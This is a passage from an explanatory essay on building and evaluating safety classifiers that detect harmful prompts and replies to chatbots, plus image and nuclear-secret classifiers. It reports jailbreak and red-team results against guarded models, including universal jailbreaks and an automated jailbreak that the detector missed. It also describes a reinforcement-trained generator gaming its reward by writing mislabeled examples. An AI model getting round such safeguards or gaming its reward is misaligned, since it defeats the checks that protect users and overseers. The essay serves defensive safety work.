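Chen and colleagues consider the difference in AUROC, about 0.04 to 0.08, acceptable in exchange for not having to know what harmful text looks like. The difference in recall is much larger. On Llama 3, the probe would miss 95 of 1,000 harmful texts, while the best safe-only method would miss 543. Llama 3 has the second-highest safe-only AUROC in the table but by far the lowest recall, so a developer who compared detectors by AUROC alone could easily pick a bad one.

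The new methods are also not clearly better than older ones. Averaged over these five models, LearnedMask-LoRA had an AUROC of 0.909 and FreqMask-KM 0.904, while a plain Gaussian mixture on the raw activations had 0.903. A version of FreqMask-KM with a separate mask for each cluster scored only 0.790, which counts somewhat against the paper's claim that its success comes from local structure.

### Harmful examples behind the scenes

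The safe-only scores are probably higher than a developer without harmful examples could achieve. Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings by AUROC, which requires harmful texts to calculate, so a developer with only safe text would have to guess the settings. These settings greatly affect the scores. On Ministral, FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.91 with 50 clusters, but 0.77 with either 25 or 100. With 100 clusters, Qwen3 needed a mask of at least 200 features to score 0.92 and fell to 0.38 with 50, whereas GPT-oss did best with 50.

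The effect of layer choice on performance is similarly unpredictable. Chen and colleagues chose one fairly late layer in each model in advance, without tuning. On Llama 3, layer 25 gave an AUROC of 0.96 on the jailbreaks, while layer 24 gave 0.80.

The safe training set also depended on earlier labelling, because somebody had to separate the safe parts of BeaverTails and ToxiGen from the harmful parts. The set contained about 206,000 texts, including those safe parts, the model's own refusals of HarmBench attacks, mathematics, code and general instructions. Including the benchmark texts and refusals made the test fairer than most of T3's, because some safe and harmful texts came from the same source.

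As with SIREN, the underlying models' safety training may have created some of the signals that these detectors use. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues faced a similar problem when they built Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), a benchmark that tests whether monitors catch failures unlike any in their training. Existing models have been trained on such large safety datasets that few failures are new to them, so the benchmark includes a restricted training set for building monitors from scratch.

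### Calibrating with a few harmful examples

In their most useful experiment, Chen and colleagues no longer used safe text alone. They added two kinds of harmless text that were new to the detectors: about 10,000 items from HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and about 44,000 from the part of HH-RLHF in which people ask for ordinary help. This roughly simulates a chatbot gaining a new group of users.

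FreqMask-KM performed poorly on the new mixture, with an AUROC between 0.27 and 0.75 depending on the model. On three of the six models the AUROC was below 0.5, so the detector usually scored a harmful text as more normal than a harmless one. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar harmless texts, it flagged between 12% and 92% of the unfamiliar ones.

The added harmless texts may not explain the whole fall in scores. The earlier scores gave equal weight to the three kinds of harm, while this test pooled all the harmful texts, so the largest group counted most. Adding harmless texts can't change how many harmful ones exceed a fixed threshold, yet recall at the same threshold was between 0% and 30%, well below the earlier figures.

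Chen and colleagues then calibrated the detector with 1% of the harmful texts, 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones and half of the familiar safe ones. They left the detector itself unchanged and replaced each score s(x) with

g(x) = a(c) × s(x) + b(c),

where c is the text's cluster and a and b are two numbers fitted separately for each cluster. They fitted them by logistic regression, so that a high value of g means a high probability of harm. Where a cluster had few labelled texts, the method kept its two numbers close to values fitted on all the clusters together.

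The correction helps only if it differs between clusters. Suppose a harmless cooking passage in cluster A scores 30 and a harmful request in cluster B scores 20. Subtracting 25 from every score would still rank the cooking passage above the harmful request. Subtracting 25 only in cluster A lowers the cooking passage to 5, so the harmful request ranks first.

Such corrections work well here because unfamiliar harmful and unfamiliar harmless texts tend to fall into different clusters. Half of the harmful texts fell into two to nine clusters, half of the unfamiliar harmless texts fell into one to three, and these two sets of clusters did not overlap. The table gives FreqMask-KM's results before and after calibration, with recall and false positives measured at the threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe texts.

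| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | Recall after | Unfamiliar harmless texts flagged, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.265 | 0.986 | 97.0% | 92.0% | 0.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 | 0.973 | 84.0% | 73.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.712 | 0.978 | 91.3% | 15.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.386 | 0.985 | 97.8% | 83.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.750 | 0.969 | 77.7% | 12.3% | 4.1% |
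| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 | 0.962 | 68.1% | 62.2% | 2.6% |

After calibration, LearnedMask-LoRA did even better, with an AUROC between 0.976 and 0.990, slightly higher than the supervised probe's on all six models.

Every model had clusters in which harmful texts lay closer to the centre than safe ones. The calibration can handle these by making a(c) negative, so that a more typical text gets a higher probability of harm. Without harmful examples, a developer would have no reason to reverse the score, and the detector would keep passing the harmful texts in those clusters because they look typical.

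The calibration used one per cent of the full harmful set, or roughly 3,100 of about 314,000 texts, many more than the 89 self-harm prompts in Llama Guard's labelled data. That is also enough to train a simple classifier directly, so the fairest comparison would be with a probe trained on the same labelled texts. If that probe did equally well, there would be little reason to begin with a one-class detector.

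With only about ten labelled examples of each kind, FreqMask-KM's AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.89. This is a large gain for an afternoon's work, but with so few examples the result depends heavily on which ones the developer has.

The calibration examples also came from the same datasets as the test, so HellaSwag and HH-RLHF texts were no longer unfamiliar to the detector. A third kind of harmless text, or a new kind of attack, might land in uncorrected clusters. A company would probably need to recalibrate whenever its users or their attacks changed.

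### What the theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about FreqMask-KM. It compares the detector fitted to n safe texts with an ideal version, which has the same design but knows the distribution of safe text exactly. Under certain conditions, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of safe texts on which the two give different verdicts is at most

η + L × (ρ + √(2s / (nπ)) × (v + B√(2 log(4K/δ)))).

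Here K is the number of clusters, π is the share of safe texts in the smallest one, and s is the largest number of masked features that vary within any cluster. The values v and B measure how spread out the clusters are, and L measures how many safe texts score close to the threshold. The terms η and ρ are errors in the clustering.

The square-root term is the useful part because its numerator contains s, which may be a few dozen, instead of the full 16,384 features. The full number matters only for choosing the mask, where the amount of safe text required grows with the logarithm of that number. Quadrupling the number of safe texts halves the square-root term. The theorem explains how a detector could learn the shape of safe text from a realistic amount of data if the clustering errors are small, but it does not prove that they are. It also assumes that the autoencoder was trained on separate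 data, whereas the experiments used the same safe texts to train the autoencoder and fit the detector.

The theorem gives no guarantee about recall. Two services could have identical safe text, but with harmful messages far from every cluster on one and close to the centres on the other. A safe-only method would build the same detector for both, with the same bound from the theorem, yet it would catch every harmful message on the first service and none on the second. More safe text would only bring the detector closer to an ideal one that fails in the same way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the question of separation "cannot be answered from local sparsity alone".

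### New attacks and narrow services

The main reason to accept lower recall on familiar attacks is the hope of catching new ones. Chen and colleagues tested this with an existing jailbreak method that keeps adjusting its prompt until the model complies. It succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to Llama 3 and 47 of 50 to Qwen2. Their detector, FreqMask-KM, flagged none of them, although the attack wasn't designed to evade it. They therefore claim only that their approach can detect new kinds of harm from people who aren't adapting to the defence.

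They also advise against using such a detector to replace a supervised one. If it flags too many harmless messages from a new group of users, the company may raise the threshold to reduce complaints, and the detector will then miss more harmful messages.

One-class detection makes more sense for a service with a narrow purpose. Ganguly and colleagues found that when the safe set consisted of math problems, nearly every method they tried could pick out texts about cooking, literature or philosophy, often almost perfectly. A company that runs a math tutor may be willing to block any recipe, so it doesn't need a detector that can tell whether the recipe is harmful.

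## Can synthetic harmful examples replace real ones?

Even a detector fitted to safe text works much better when it is calibrated with some harmful examples. A developer who has none can ask a language model to write them, as OpenAI did when it built its filter. Synthetic examples have worked well for narrow subjects that experts can describe in detail, such as chemical weapons. They are less reliable for the wide range of abuse that a chat service receives, and developers still need real cases to see what the generator left out.

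### From rules to training data

Suppose an online marketplace wants to stop people selling prescription medicines and has no examples of such messages. It could proceed as follows:

1. Write down what is prohibited, such as offering antibiotics without a prescription, and what is permitted but looks similar, such as asking how to store insulin.
2. Have a model write many texts of each kind.
3. Vary them by translating, paraphrasing, adding typing errors and changing the tone.
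4. Delete refusals, irrelevant texts and texts that don't match their label.
5. Train the judge on the rest, usually together with ordinary text from people.
6. Test the judge on real messages.

Each synthetic text gets the label of the category the model was asked to write, so nobody has to label it. The label is wrong whenever the model strays from its instructions. For example, if the model is asked for a question about storing insulin but writes an offer to sell some, the offer is labeled safe, and the judge will be trained to treat such offers as safe.

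Rules for generating synthetic examples need to define permitted content as carefully as prohibited content. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open guard model, each rule describes the harmful behaviour along with legitimate contexts such as journalism and victim support. The developers set these rules before generating any text. A category name alone, such as "self-harm", would not give the generator a clear boundary between discussion and dangerous assistance.

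### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-known judges of this kind screen content for Anthropic's Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one classifier that checks the user's input and another that checks the model's output. Both learn mainly from synthetic examples based on a constitution, a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content.

For the chemical-weapons classifiers, the restricted topics are acquiring, producing and weaponising the most dangerous chemicals. The permitted topics include school chemistry, everyday subjects such as gardening, and crimes unrelated to chemical weapons. The classifiers therefore learn to allow requests for help with counterfeiting money, so other safeguards have to catch those requests.

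The researchers generate the requests and replies with a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trains to assist users without training it to refuse. They use other prompts to translate and paraphrase the requests and replies or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless text from contractors, which helps limit false alarms.

Supplementing that harmless text with synthetic examples of content the constitution permits improved robustness by over 40%. Without these examples, a classifier is likely to give harmless chemistry questions high scores, which forces the developer to raise the threshold.

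Sharma and colleagues got their best results by starting from a model that had only been pretrained. Starting from a safety-trained model made the classifiers worse, probably because such a model may treat any discussion of explosives as harmful. A judge evidently doesn't need general safety training first if its own training data is good enough.

### Scoring a reply as it appears

Chatbots display their replies while writing them, so classifying only the finished reply would be too late. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

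During training, every partial reply carries the label of the full one. The estimate after token t is

p(t) = (1 − w) × q(t) + w × max q(s) over all s up to t,

where q(t) is the classifier's raw estimate at that token. The weight w starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Suppose the raw estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3. With w at 0, the final estimate is 0.3. With w at 1, it is 0.7, which matches how the system works in use: with a threshold of 0.6, it would have stopped at the second token and could not have changed its mind at the third. Starting with w at 0 makes the training more stable.

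The researchers tested whether the classifier stops replies early enough, using 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts. In 117 of them, it let harmful information through before stopping the reply.

### Refusals, costs and red teams

Anthropic has tested three main versions against people trying to break them. A universal jailbreak is one that gets detailed answers to essentially all the forbidden questions in a test.

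| | Prototype | Chemical-weapons version | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in real traffic | about 44% | 0.38 points above the unguarded model | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | – | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Human testing | over 3,000 hours | about 3,700 hours | about 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prototype's result is the least informative, because a system that refuses 44% of traffic is unusable. The 183 active participants could earn up to $15,000, and none of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Sharma and colleagues think many of the higher-scoring answers exploited the grading and were less useful than their scores suggest.

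The chemical-weapons version was practical to run. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But software generated those jailbreaks, and the researchers had chosen the classifiers' thresholds partly by their performance on such attacks. The test is more convincing because some attacks used techniques absent from the training data, but people can still invent attacks that the software did not generate.

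According to Anthropic's account, the system held out for five days in a public demo in February 2025 before four participants got past all eight questions. One had a universal jailbreak and another had something close to it. The 339 participants counted had each passed at least one question, and an automatic grader told them which answers were good enough. A real attacker wouldn't have that help, but would have more than a week.

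The classifiers also wrongly flagged 26% of the questions in a graduate-level chemistry set, compared with 1.5% in an easier one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so part of the problem was probably a lack of knowledge. Anthropic's safeguards have continued to overblock science. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives.

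### The successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the successor system. A linear probe on Claude's activations checks every exchange using very little extra compute. It sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the user's request. The final score is a weighted average of the two raw scores, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The combination works well because the probe's and classifier's errors overlap less than those of two separate classifiers.

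Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. The baseline for that figure is the original system's 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals, which was measured on only 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. The paper also reports that the previous generation refused 0.073% of production traffic, and against that rate the drop is about a third. The reduction in compute is much larger.

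The evidence for better security is suggestive. Red teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. At the old rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Participants in the bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

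These results are still the best evidence that synthetic training transfers to real cases, because the attackers were people and had no reason to write like the generator. But Anthropic also used real attacks. For the intermediate version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold so that it would flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. They tested their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teamers whose exchanges had never been used to train a classifier, which suggests that other red teamers' exchanges had been. A small company could copy the constitution and the method of generating examples, but would find the red-teaming harder to afford.

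### BingoGuard's levels of harm

Chemical weapons are an unusually well-defined subject, but *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) applied synthetic data to 11 subjects, including hate, privacy, self-harm and weapons. Each subject has a rubric with one safe level and four levels of harm. In the privacy rubric, an educational account of a data breach is at level 1, general information about methods at level 2, detailed instructions for attacking someone's privacy at level 3, and actionable instructions that threaten a whole group at level 4.

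The user requests came from existing datasets, and only the replies were new. Ordinary models would have refused to write most of these replies, so the researchers fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests. Other models rewrote its answers to fit each of the four levels, and human annotators kept 1,733 that matched the rubric. The researchers used part of this set to fine-tune a separate group of generators for each level, and the rest for the test set.

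The researchers then trained a first judge, searched for new replies that it wrongly passed, and used them to replace easier ones in the training data. If WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 also considered a reply safe, the researchers assumed that the generator had failed to produce anything harmful and left the reply out. This removes some bad labels, but also any harmful reply that all three judges miss. One round of replacement raised the average F1 on three public tests from 82.1 to 84.1.

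The final training set has 54,897 examples: 35,575 requests, 16,722 replies and 2,600 examples for learning the levels. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies that each judge detected in BingoGuard's own test.

| Judge | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BingoGuard-8B | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7 | 69.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
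| WildGuard | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 |

The low scores at level 1 are partly a matter of policy. Yin and colleagues left that level out of the training for safe-or-unsafe verdicts because including it made the judge worse on benchmarks that probably treat such replies as safe. The level 2 scores are more informative. WildGuard detects only half of these milder replies, and the researchers suspect its training data consists mostly of severe examples.

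This test favors BingoGuard because its generators learned from the same annotated set. Public benchmarks are a better guide, and Llama Guard 3 is a good comparison because both judges use the same base model and prompt format. BingoGuard's F1 was 86.4 on BeaverTails, compared with 69.7 for Llama Guard, and 80.1 on WildGuard's replies, compared with 70.2. But BingoGuard had trained on requests from both datasets. On HarmBench, which was not a source of its training data, it led by only 86.4 to 84.9, although Llama Guard's higher score there left less room for improvement.

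Teaching the judge to name the severity levels had almost no effect on its safe-or-unsafe verdicts. Its average F1 was 84.5 without that task, slightly higher than with it. But the trained judge was much better at assigning levels than GPT-4o with five worked examples, with an average F1 of 78.4 compared to 54.3. A company that wants to block only serious harm can use these levels. The judge's confidence is a poor substitute, because BingoGuard's average probability of "unsafe" was above 0.9 at every level.

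Yin and colleagues did not release their generators, because these models answer harmful requests. They also withheld the discarded replies and gave only authorised researchers access to the dataset. Anyone who wants to repeat the work has to build such a model and keep it secure. Synthetic data spared Yin and colleagues from collecting thousands of harmful replies, but they still needed harmful examples to make the generators and people to read the results.

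### What the generator doesn't write

Synthetic examples can train a judge only on the kinds of harm that their generator produces. Suppose those kinds make up 80% of the harmful messages that a service receives, and the judge catches 95% of them but only 10% of the rest. Its recall on real messages is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%. A test written by the same generator would show 95% recall, however many examples it included.

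Synthetic examples can also cover the right subject in the wrong style. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Apple on a judge with only 300 million parameters. Adding 100,000 synthetic requests to its training data raised its F1 on ToxicChat's real prompts from 0.49 to 0.59. With a million synthetic requests, its F1 was 0.55.

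They then used an encoder to compare the synthetic requests with real ones of the same class, and discarded synthetic requests with a similarity below 0.60 out of 1. Training on this smaller set gave an F1 of 0.77. Resemblance to real prompts evidently mattered more than quantity, but a developer needs some real harmful prompts to measure that resemblance.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another way Anthropic looks for misuse that its classifiers miss, in which Claude assesses each conversation immediately after replying. Since June 2026, this has uncovered large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had missed, and has helped it improve its other classifiers. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.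 These figures measure agreement with another model, so they leave out any misuse that both miss.

### Generating harder examples

A developer can train the generator to produce examples that the judge is likely to get wrong, before real cases expose the gap. Ilin and colleagues first trained their small judge on public data and measured its loss on each example, which is high when the judge gives the example's label a low probability. They discarded the 20% with the highest loss as probable labelling errors and kept the remaining examples with above-average loss. They then fine-tuned a larger model on these difficult cases, had it write 10,000 more, and trained the judge on the new examples.

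A second approach used reinforcement learning, rewarding the generator directly for texts with a high loss. The table shows the judge's results on ToxicChat.

| Training data | F1 | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| With texts from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| With texts from the rewarded generator | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| After a second round of rewards | 0.470 | 0.694 |

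The fine-tuned generator improved the judge's ranking of texts but lowered its F1. F1 depends on the threshold, so choosing a new one might have recovered some of the loss. The second round of rewards made both measures worse.

The generator learned to write unsafe texts with safe labels and safe texts with unsafe labels, because it received a higher reward for mislabeled texts. Suppose its instructions are to write a safe prompt. If it does so and the judge correctly gives the prompt a 90% probability of being safe, the reward is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. If it writes a plainly harmful prompt instead, the judge may give "safe" a probability of only 5%, and the reward is −ln 0.05, or about 3. A separate check that each text fits its label would remove this incentive, provided that the checker is better than the judge.

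HarmAug, a 2024 method for small judges, also adds harmful prompts written by a model, but trains the judge to imitate a larger judge. In Ilin and colleagues' comparison, HarmAug has an F1 of 0.67 on ToxicChat and 0.81 on the dataset that OpenAI released in 2022. Their own judge, trained with the fine-tuned generator, scores 0.57 and 0.62. Their judge does better on WildGuard's prompts, with 0.85 against 0.76, but it had learned from WildGuard's training data. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's dataset contains kinds of harm their training data barely covered.

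### Making 200 labels go further

A developer with a large pile of unlabelled messages can also use those directly. Semi-supervised learning starts with a few labelled examples and lets the judge label some of the rest. Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, tested three versions of this idea. The simplest, FixMatch, works like this:

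1. The judge learns from the labelled examples.
2. It predicts a label for a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled text.
3. If its confidence exceeds a threshold, the prediction becomes a provisional label.
4. The judge learns to give the same label to a heavily altered copy.

The total loss is L = L(labelled) + λ × L(unlabelled), where λ sets how much the provisional labels count. MultiMatch, a more elaborate version, checks the labels from three sets of outputs against one another.

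The heavy alterations have to preserve what makes a text harmful. Translating a text into another language and back, a common method, sometimes changed the meaning completely or hardly altered the text. Dinută and colleagues instead had language models find the words that might suggest harm, replace them with others that kept the intent, and lightly paraphrase the rest.

They used WildGuard's data and hid most of the labels. The table gives F1 for harmful prompts, with MultiMatch using the new alterations.

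| Labelled examples | WildGuard, labels only | WildGuard, MultiMatch | OpenAI's dataset, labels only | OpenAI's dataset, MultiMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 0.531 | 0.589 |
| 2,000 | 0.828 | 0.856 | 0.659 | 0.585 |
| about 77,000 | 0.870 | – | – | – |

With 2,000 labels, MultiMatch came within 1.4 points of a judge that had all 77,000. For a model this small, the first 2,000 labels are worth collecting, but collecting more indefinitely is not. Going from 200 to 2,000 labels without any semi-supervised learning raised F1 by eight points, while using MultiMatch with 200 labels raised it by less than five. At 30 seconds a text, the extra 1,800 labels would take 15 hours.

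With 2,000 labels, semi-supervised learning made the judge seven points worse on OpenAI's dataset. The unlabelled texts all came from WildGuard, so the judge may have adapted to that dataset at the expense of others. Dinută and colleagues recommend drawing unlabelled texts from several sources.

The method also reduces the need to label harmful examples, but not the need to collect them. The unlabelled pool contained many harmful prompts because WildGuard's creators had included them, and about 85% of WildGuard's training data was itself synthetic. If only 1% of a service's messages are harmful, a pool of 77,000 would contain about 770 harmful ones. A judge given 200 labelled texts would have to pick those out from more than 76,000 harmless messages before it could learn from them.

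## What is done when the real examples are illegal or secret?

A developer who trains a judge on synthetic examples can usually check it against real ones. An ordinary developer can't do this for child sexual abuse material, which is a crime to possess, or for nuclear weapons secrets, which governments keep classified. Making synthetic abuse images is also a crime in the US and the UK. Companies have therefore built detectors for both subjects with help from organisations that may lawfully hold the real material.

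### Known images and new ones

In the United States, the main such organisation for abuse images is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that runs the CyberTipline, where companies report the images they find. British police keep abuse images in the Child Abuse Image Database, which holds millions of files, according to the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

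Companies can recognise known abusive images without keeping copies of them. A program calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, from each image that an authorised organisation has confirmed as abusive. The company then calculates the hash of every upload and compares it with a list of the hashes of confirmed images. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* directs developers to lists from NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity.

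A hash list can't identify an image that nobody has added to it. British border officers can scan a traveller's phone for images in the police database in about 15 seconds, but the UK government acknowledges that the scan will miss newly made material. AI has added to the supply of new material. The Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies only 13 the year before.

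To find new images, a company needs a classifier that estimates how likely an image is to show abuse. Google and the child-safety organisation Thorn already offered such classifiers, but anyone developing a new one needs access to real examples.

### OpenAI's image classifier

OpenAI released its own classifier on 16 November 2026 and announced it in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. It judges images, unlike moderation judges that read text, but it raises the same problem of missing examples. NCMEC helped design, train and evaluate it. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that this partnership let OpenAI use access-controlled data from past cases.

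Vetted organisations can use the classifier for free. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), they must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. The classifier also gives a separate signal when an image may be AI-generated.

Along with the classifier, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document that describes a model's data, performance and limits. ROOST calls it the first for a classifier of this kind. The card defines the categories of material, gives basic details of the training and test data, and reports both an offline evaluation on a fixed set of images and an online one on real traffic. Precision can differ greatly between the two evaluations, partly because abusive images are much rarer in real traffic.

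The most quoted result comes from OpenAI's own comparison of its new classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would catch about as many abusive images while cutting the total number of flags by 48%, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), OpenAI said it was using Thorn's classifier on uploads, so that may be the existing tool.

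If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 300 were abusive, the new classifier would flag 520 and find about the same 300, raising precision from 30% to 58%. OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse follows from its other two figures (1 / 0.52 = 1.92). The comparison also implies that at least about 48% of the old tool's flags were wrong, because the new classifier found about as many abusive images with 48% fewer flags. This is a large improvement for reviewers, but the comparison doesn't include recall for either tool, so both could have missed many of the same abusive images.

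Three companies that tried the classifier early reported other results, which measure different things.

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material | Precision at a high threshold |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often the company acted on a flag |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations | Recall on one kind of image |

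The companies have different users, fal counted only high-confidence flags, and a company may decide against a ban even when a flag is correct. The gap between 72% and one in four therefore doesn't show that the classifier worked three times as well for fal.

### Whom the classifier misses

The model card also reports recall by the apparent age, race and sex of the children. Rodriguez and colleagues point out a serious disparity by race. The classifier flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. At those rates, it would miss about 387 of every 1,000 abusive images of Black children, and 97 to 155 of every 1,000 for the other groups.

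Chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if only 100 of the test images carried that tag, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 71%, well below the figure for any other group. The cause could be the training images, the tags or the classifier. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the tags are a rough guide at best.

Rodriguez and colleagues nonetheless praise OpenAI for publishing the figures. Companies have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers for this work, and without model cards outsiders can't tell whether the others have the same gap or a worse one. Co-author Camille François works at ROOST, which OpenAI chose as a launch partner, so the praise isn't entirely independent. I still give it some weight, because the article shows OpenAI's least flattering number to readers who might never have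 opened the model card.

ROOST also notes in the card that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. A company that hosts mostly video would therefore have little basis for relying on it.

### What carries over to text

A language-model judge with good average recall may do badly on one dialect or language, and its developer will notice only if the test set is large enough to measure recall separately for each.

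Text judges have an advantage because a language model can learn about child abuse from court reports, news and survivors' accounts, without any illegal images, and a written policy can define what is prohibited. Cases that involve both images and text are harder. OpenAI has seen users upload abuse images and ask for detailed descriptions, or use them in a fictional role-play, so the judge may have to consider the image and the conversation together.

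Developers of text judges can also break the criminal law by collecting training examples. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, it is an offence to possess an item containing advice on sexually abusing children. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends this to advice on creating abuse images and adds a similar offence in Scotland, although neither change took effect when the Act became law. A developer would need to consult a lawyer before collecting grooming advice to train a judge. The Scottish offence has a defence for people with a legitimate reason, but it is unclear from the Act's wording whether training a judge counts as one.

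### Permission to test

Testing whether a model will produce abuse material requires trying to make it do so, and a successful test creates illegal material. In 2025, OpenAI said that US law prohibits red-teaming models with such material, even if it is simulated. The company supported a New York bill to protect businesses that responsibly detect, classify and report it, but a state law could not lift the federal ban on possession.

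Britain has chosen to authorise particular testers. While the bill was in Parliament, Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*, explained the government's plan to let ministers make regulations giving authorised testers a defence to specified offences. The plan covered abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent. It also covered advice on grooming, which matters for chatbots that produce only text. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

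The resulting law lets ministers permit testing, but a developer can't begin until Parliament has approved the regulations and ministers have authorised the tester. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government promised strict operational safeguards and said the regulations could make it an offence to break the conditions.

The Act separately bans AI models made or adapted to create abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The ban had not come into force when the Act became law. It has defences for people preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence services and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. The UK government says the testing power could let approved organisations possess such models, for example to find out what they can do.

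Permission to test a chatbot may not include permission to use the results to build a judge. A tester might be allowed to check whether a model produces grooming advice but have to destroy the results afterwards. The new law would help with the shortage of training examples only if the regulations allowed testers to keep the material or to train on it before destroying it.

### A classifier for nuclear secrets

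The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, knows which questions about them are dangerous but can't tell a private company everything it knows. In April 2024, its staff began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

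After a year of this work, the agency and the company began to build a classifier for Claude's conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the process:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators that distinguish questions about building weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a level of classification that allowed it to share the contents with Anthropic.
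2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from the NNSA's example prompts, Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some dangerous and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
4. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

Because the prompts were synthetic, the agency didn't have to reveal secrets and the company didn't have to hand over users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that more than 300 were used.

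The classifier detected 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Because all its errors were misses, dividing the overall error rate (3.8%) by the miss rate (5.2%) gives the share of prompts that were dangerous, about 73%. With 300 prompts, about 80 would have been harmless.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of such prompts would have about a 9% chance of flagging none of the 80. If a service received 1,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects for every dangerous one, that classifier would raise about 30 false alarms for each dangerous conversation. The scores may also be too high if Anthropic had refined the classifier on some of the same prompts.

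The classifier flagged some legitimate discussion when Anthropic tried it on a percentage of real Claude traffic, although the company had taken the result to suggest that it would not. News from the Middle East had prompted many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. Another Anthropic tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Real users had asked about things that fell between the clearly harmful and clearly harmless examples in the synthetic prompts.

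The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who were sending dangerous prompts without knowing it was running. This is better evidence than another synthetic test, but Anthropic's account doesn't include how many prompts they sent, how many got through, or the classifier's recall or precision on real traffic.

The classifier may also have gaps that Anthropic cannot find. If an indicator would reveal a secret, the NNSA would presumably have to leave it off the list, and the classifier could then miss the questions the agency worries about most. Only the agency could check for this, by running the classifier on its own questions in a secure environment.

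### Depending on the organisation that holds the data

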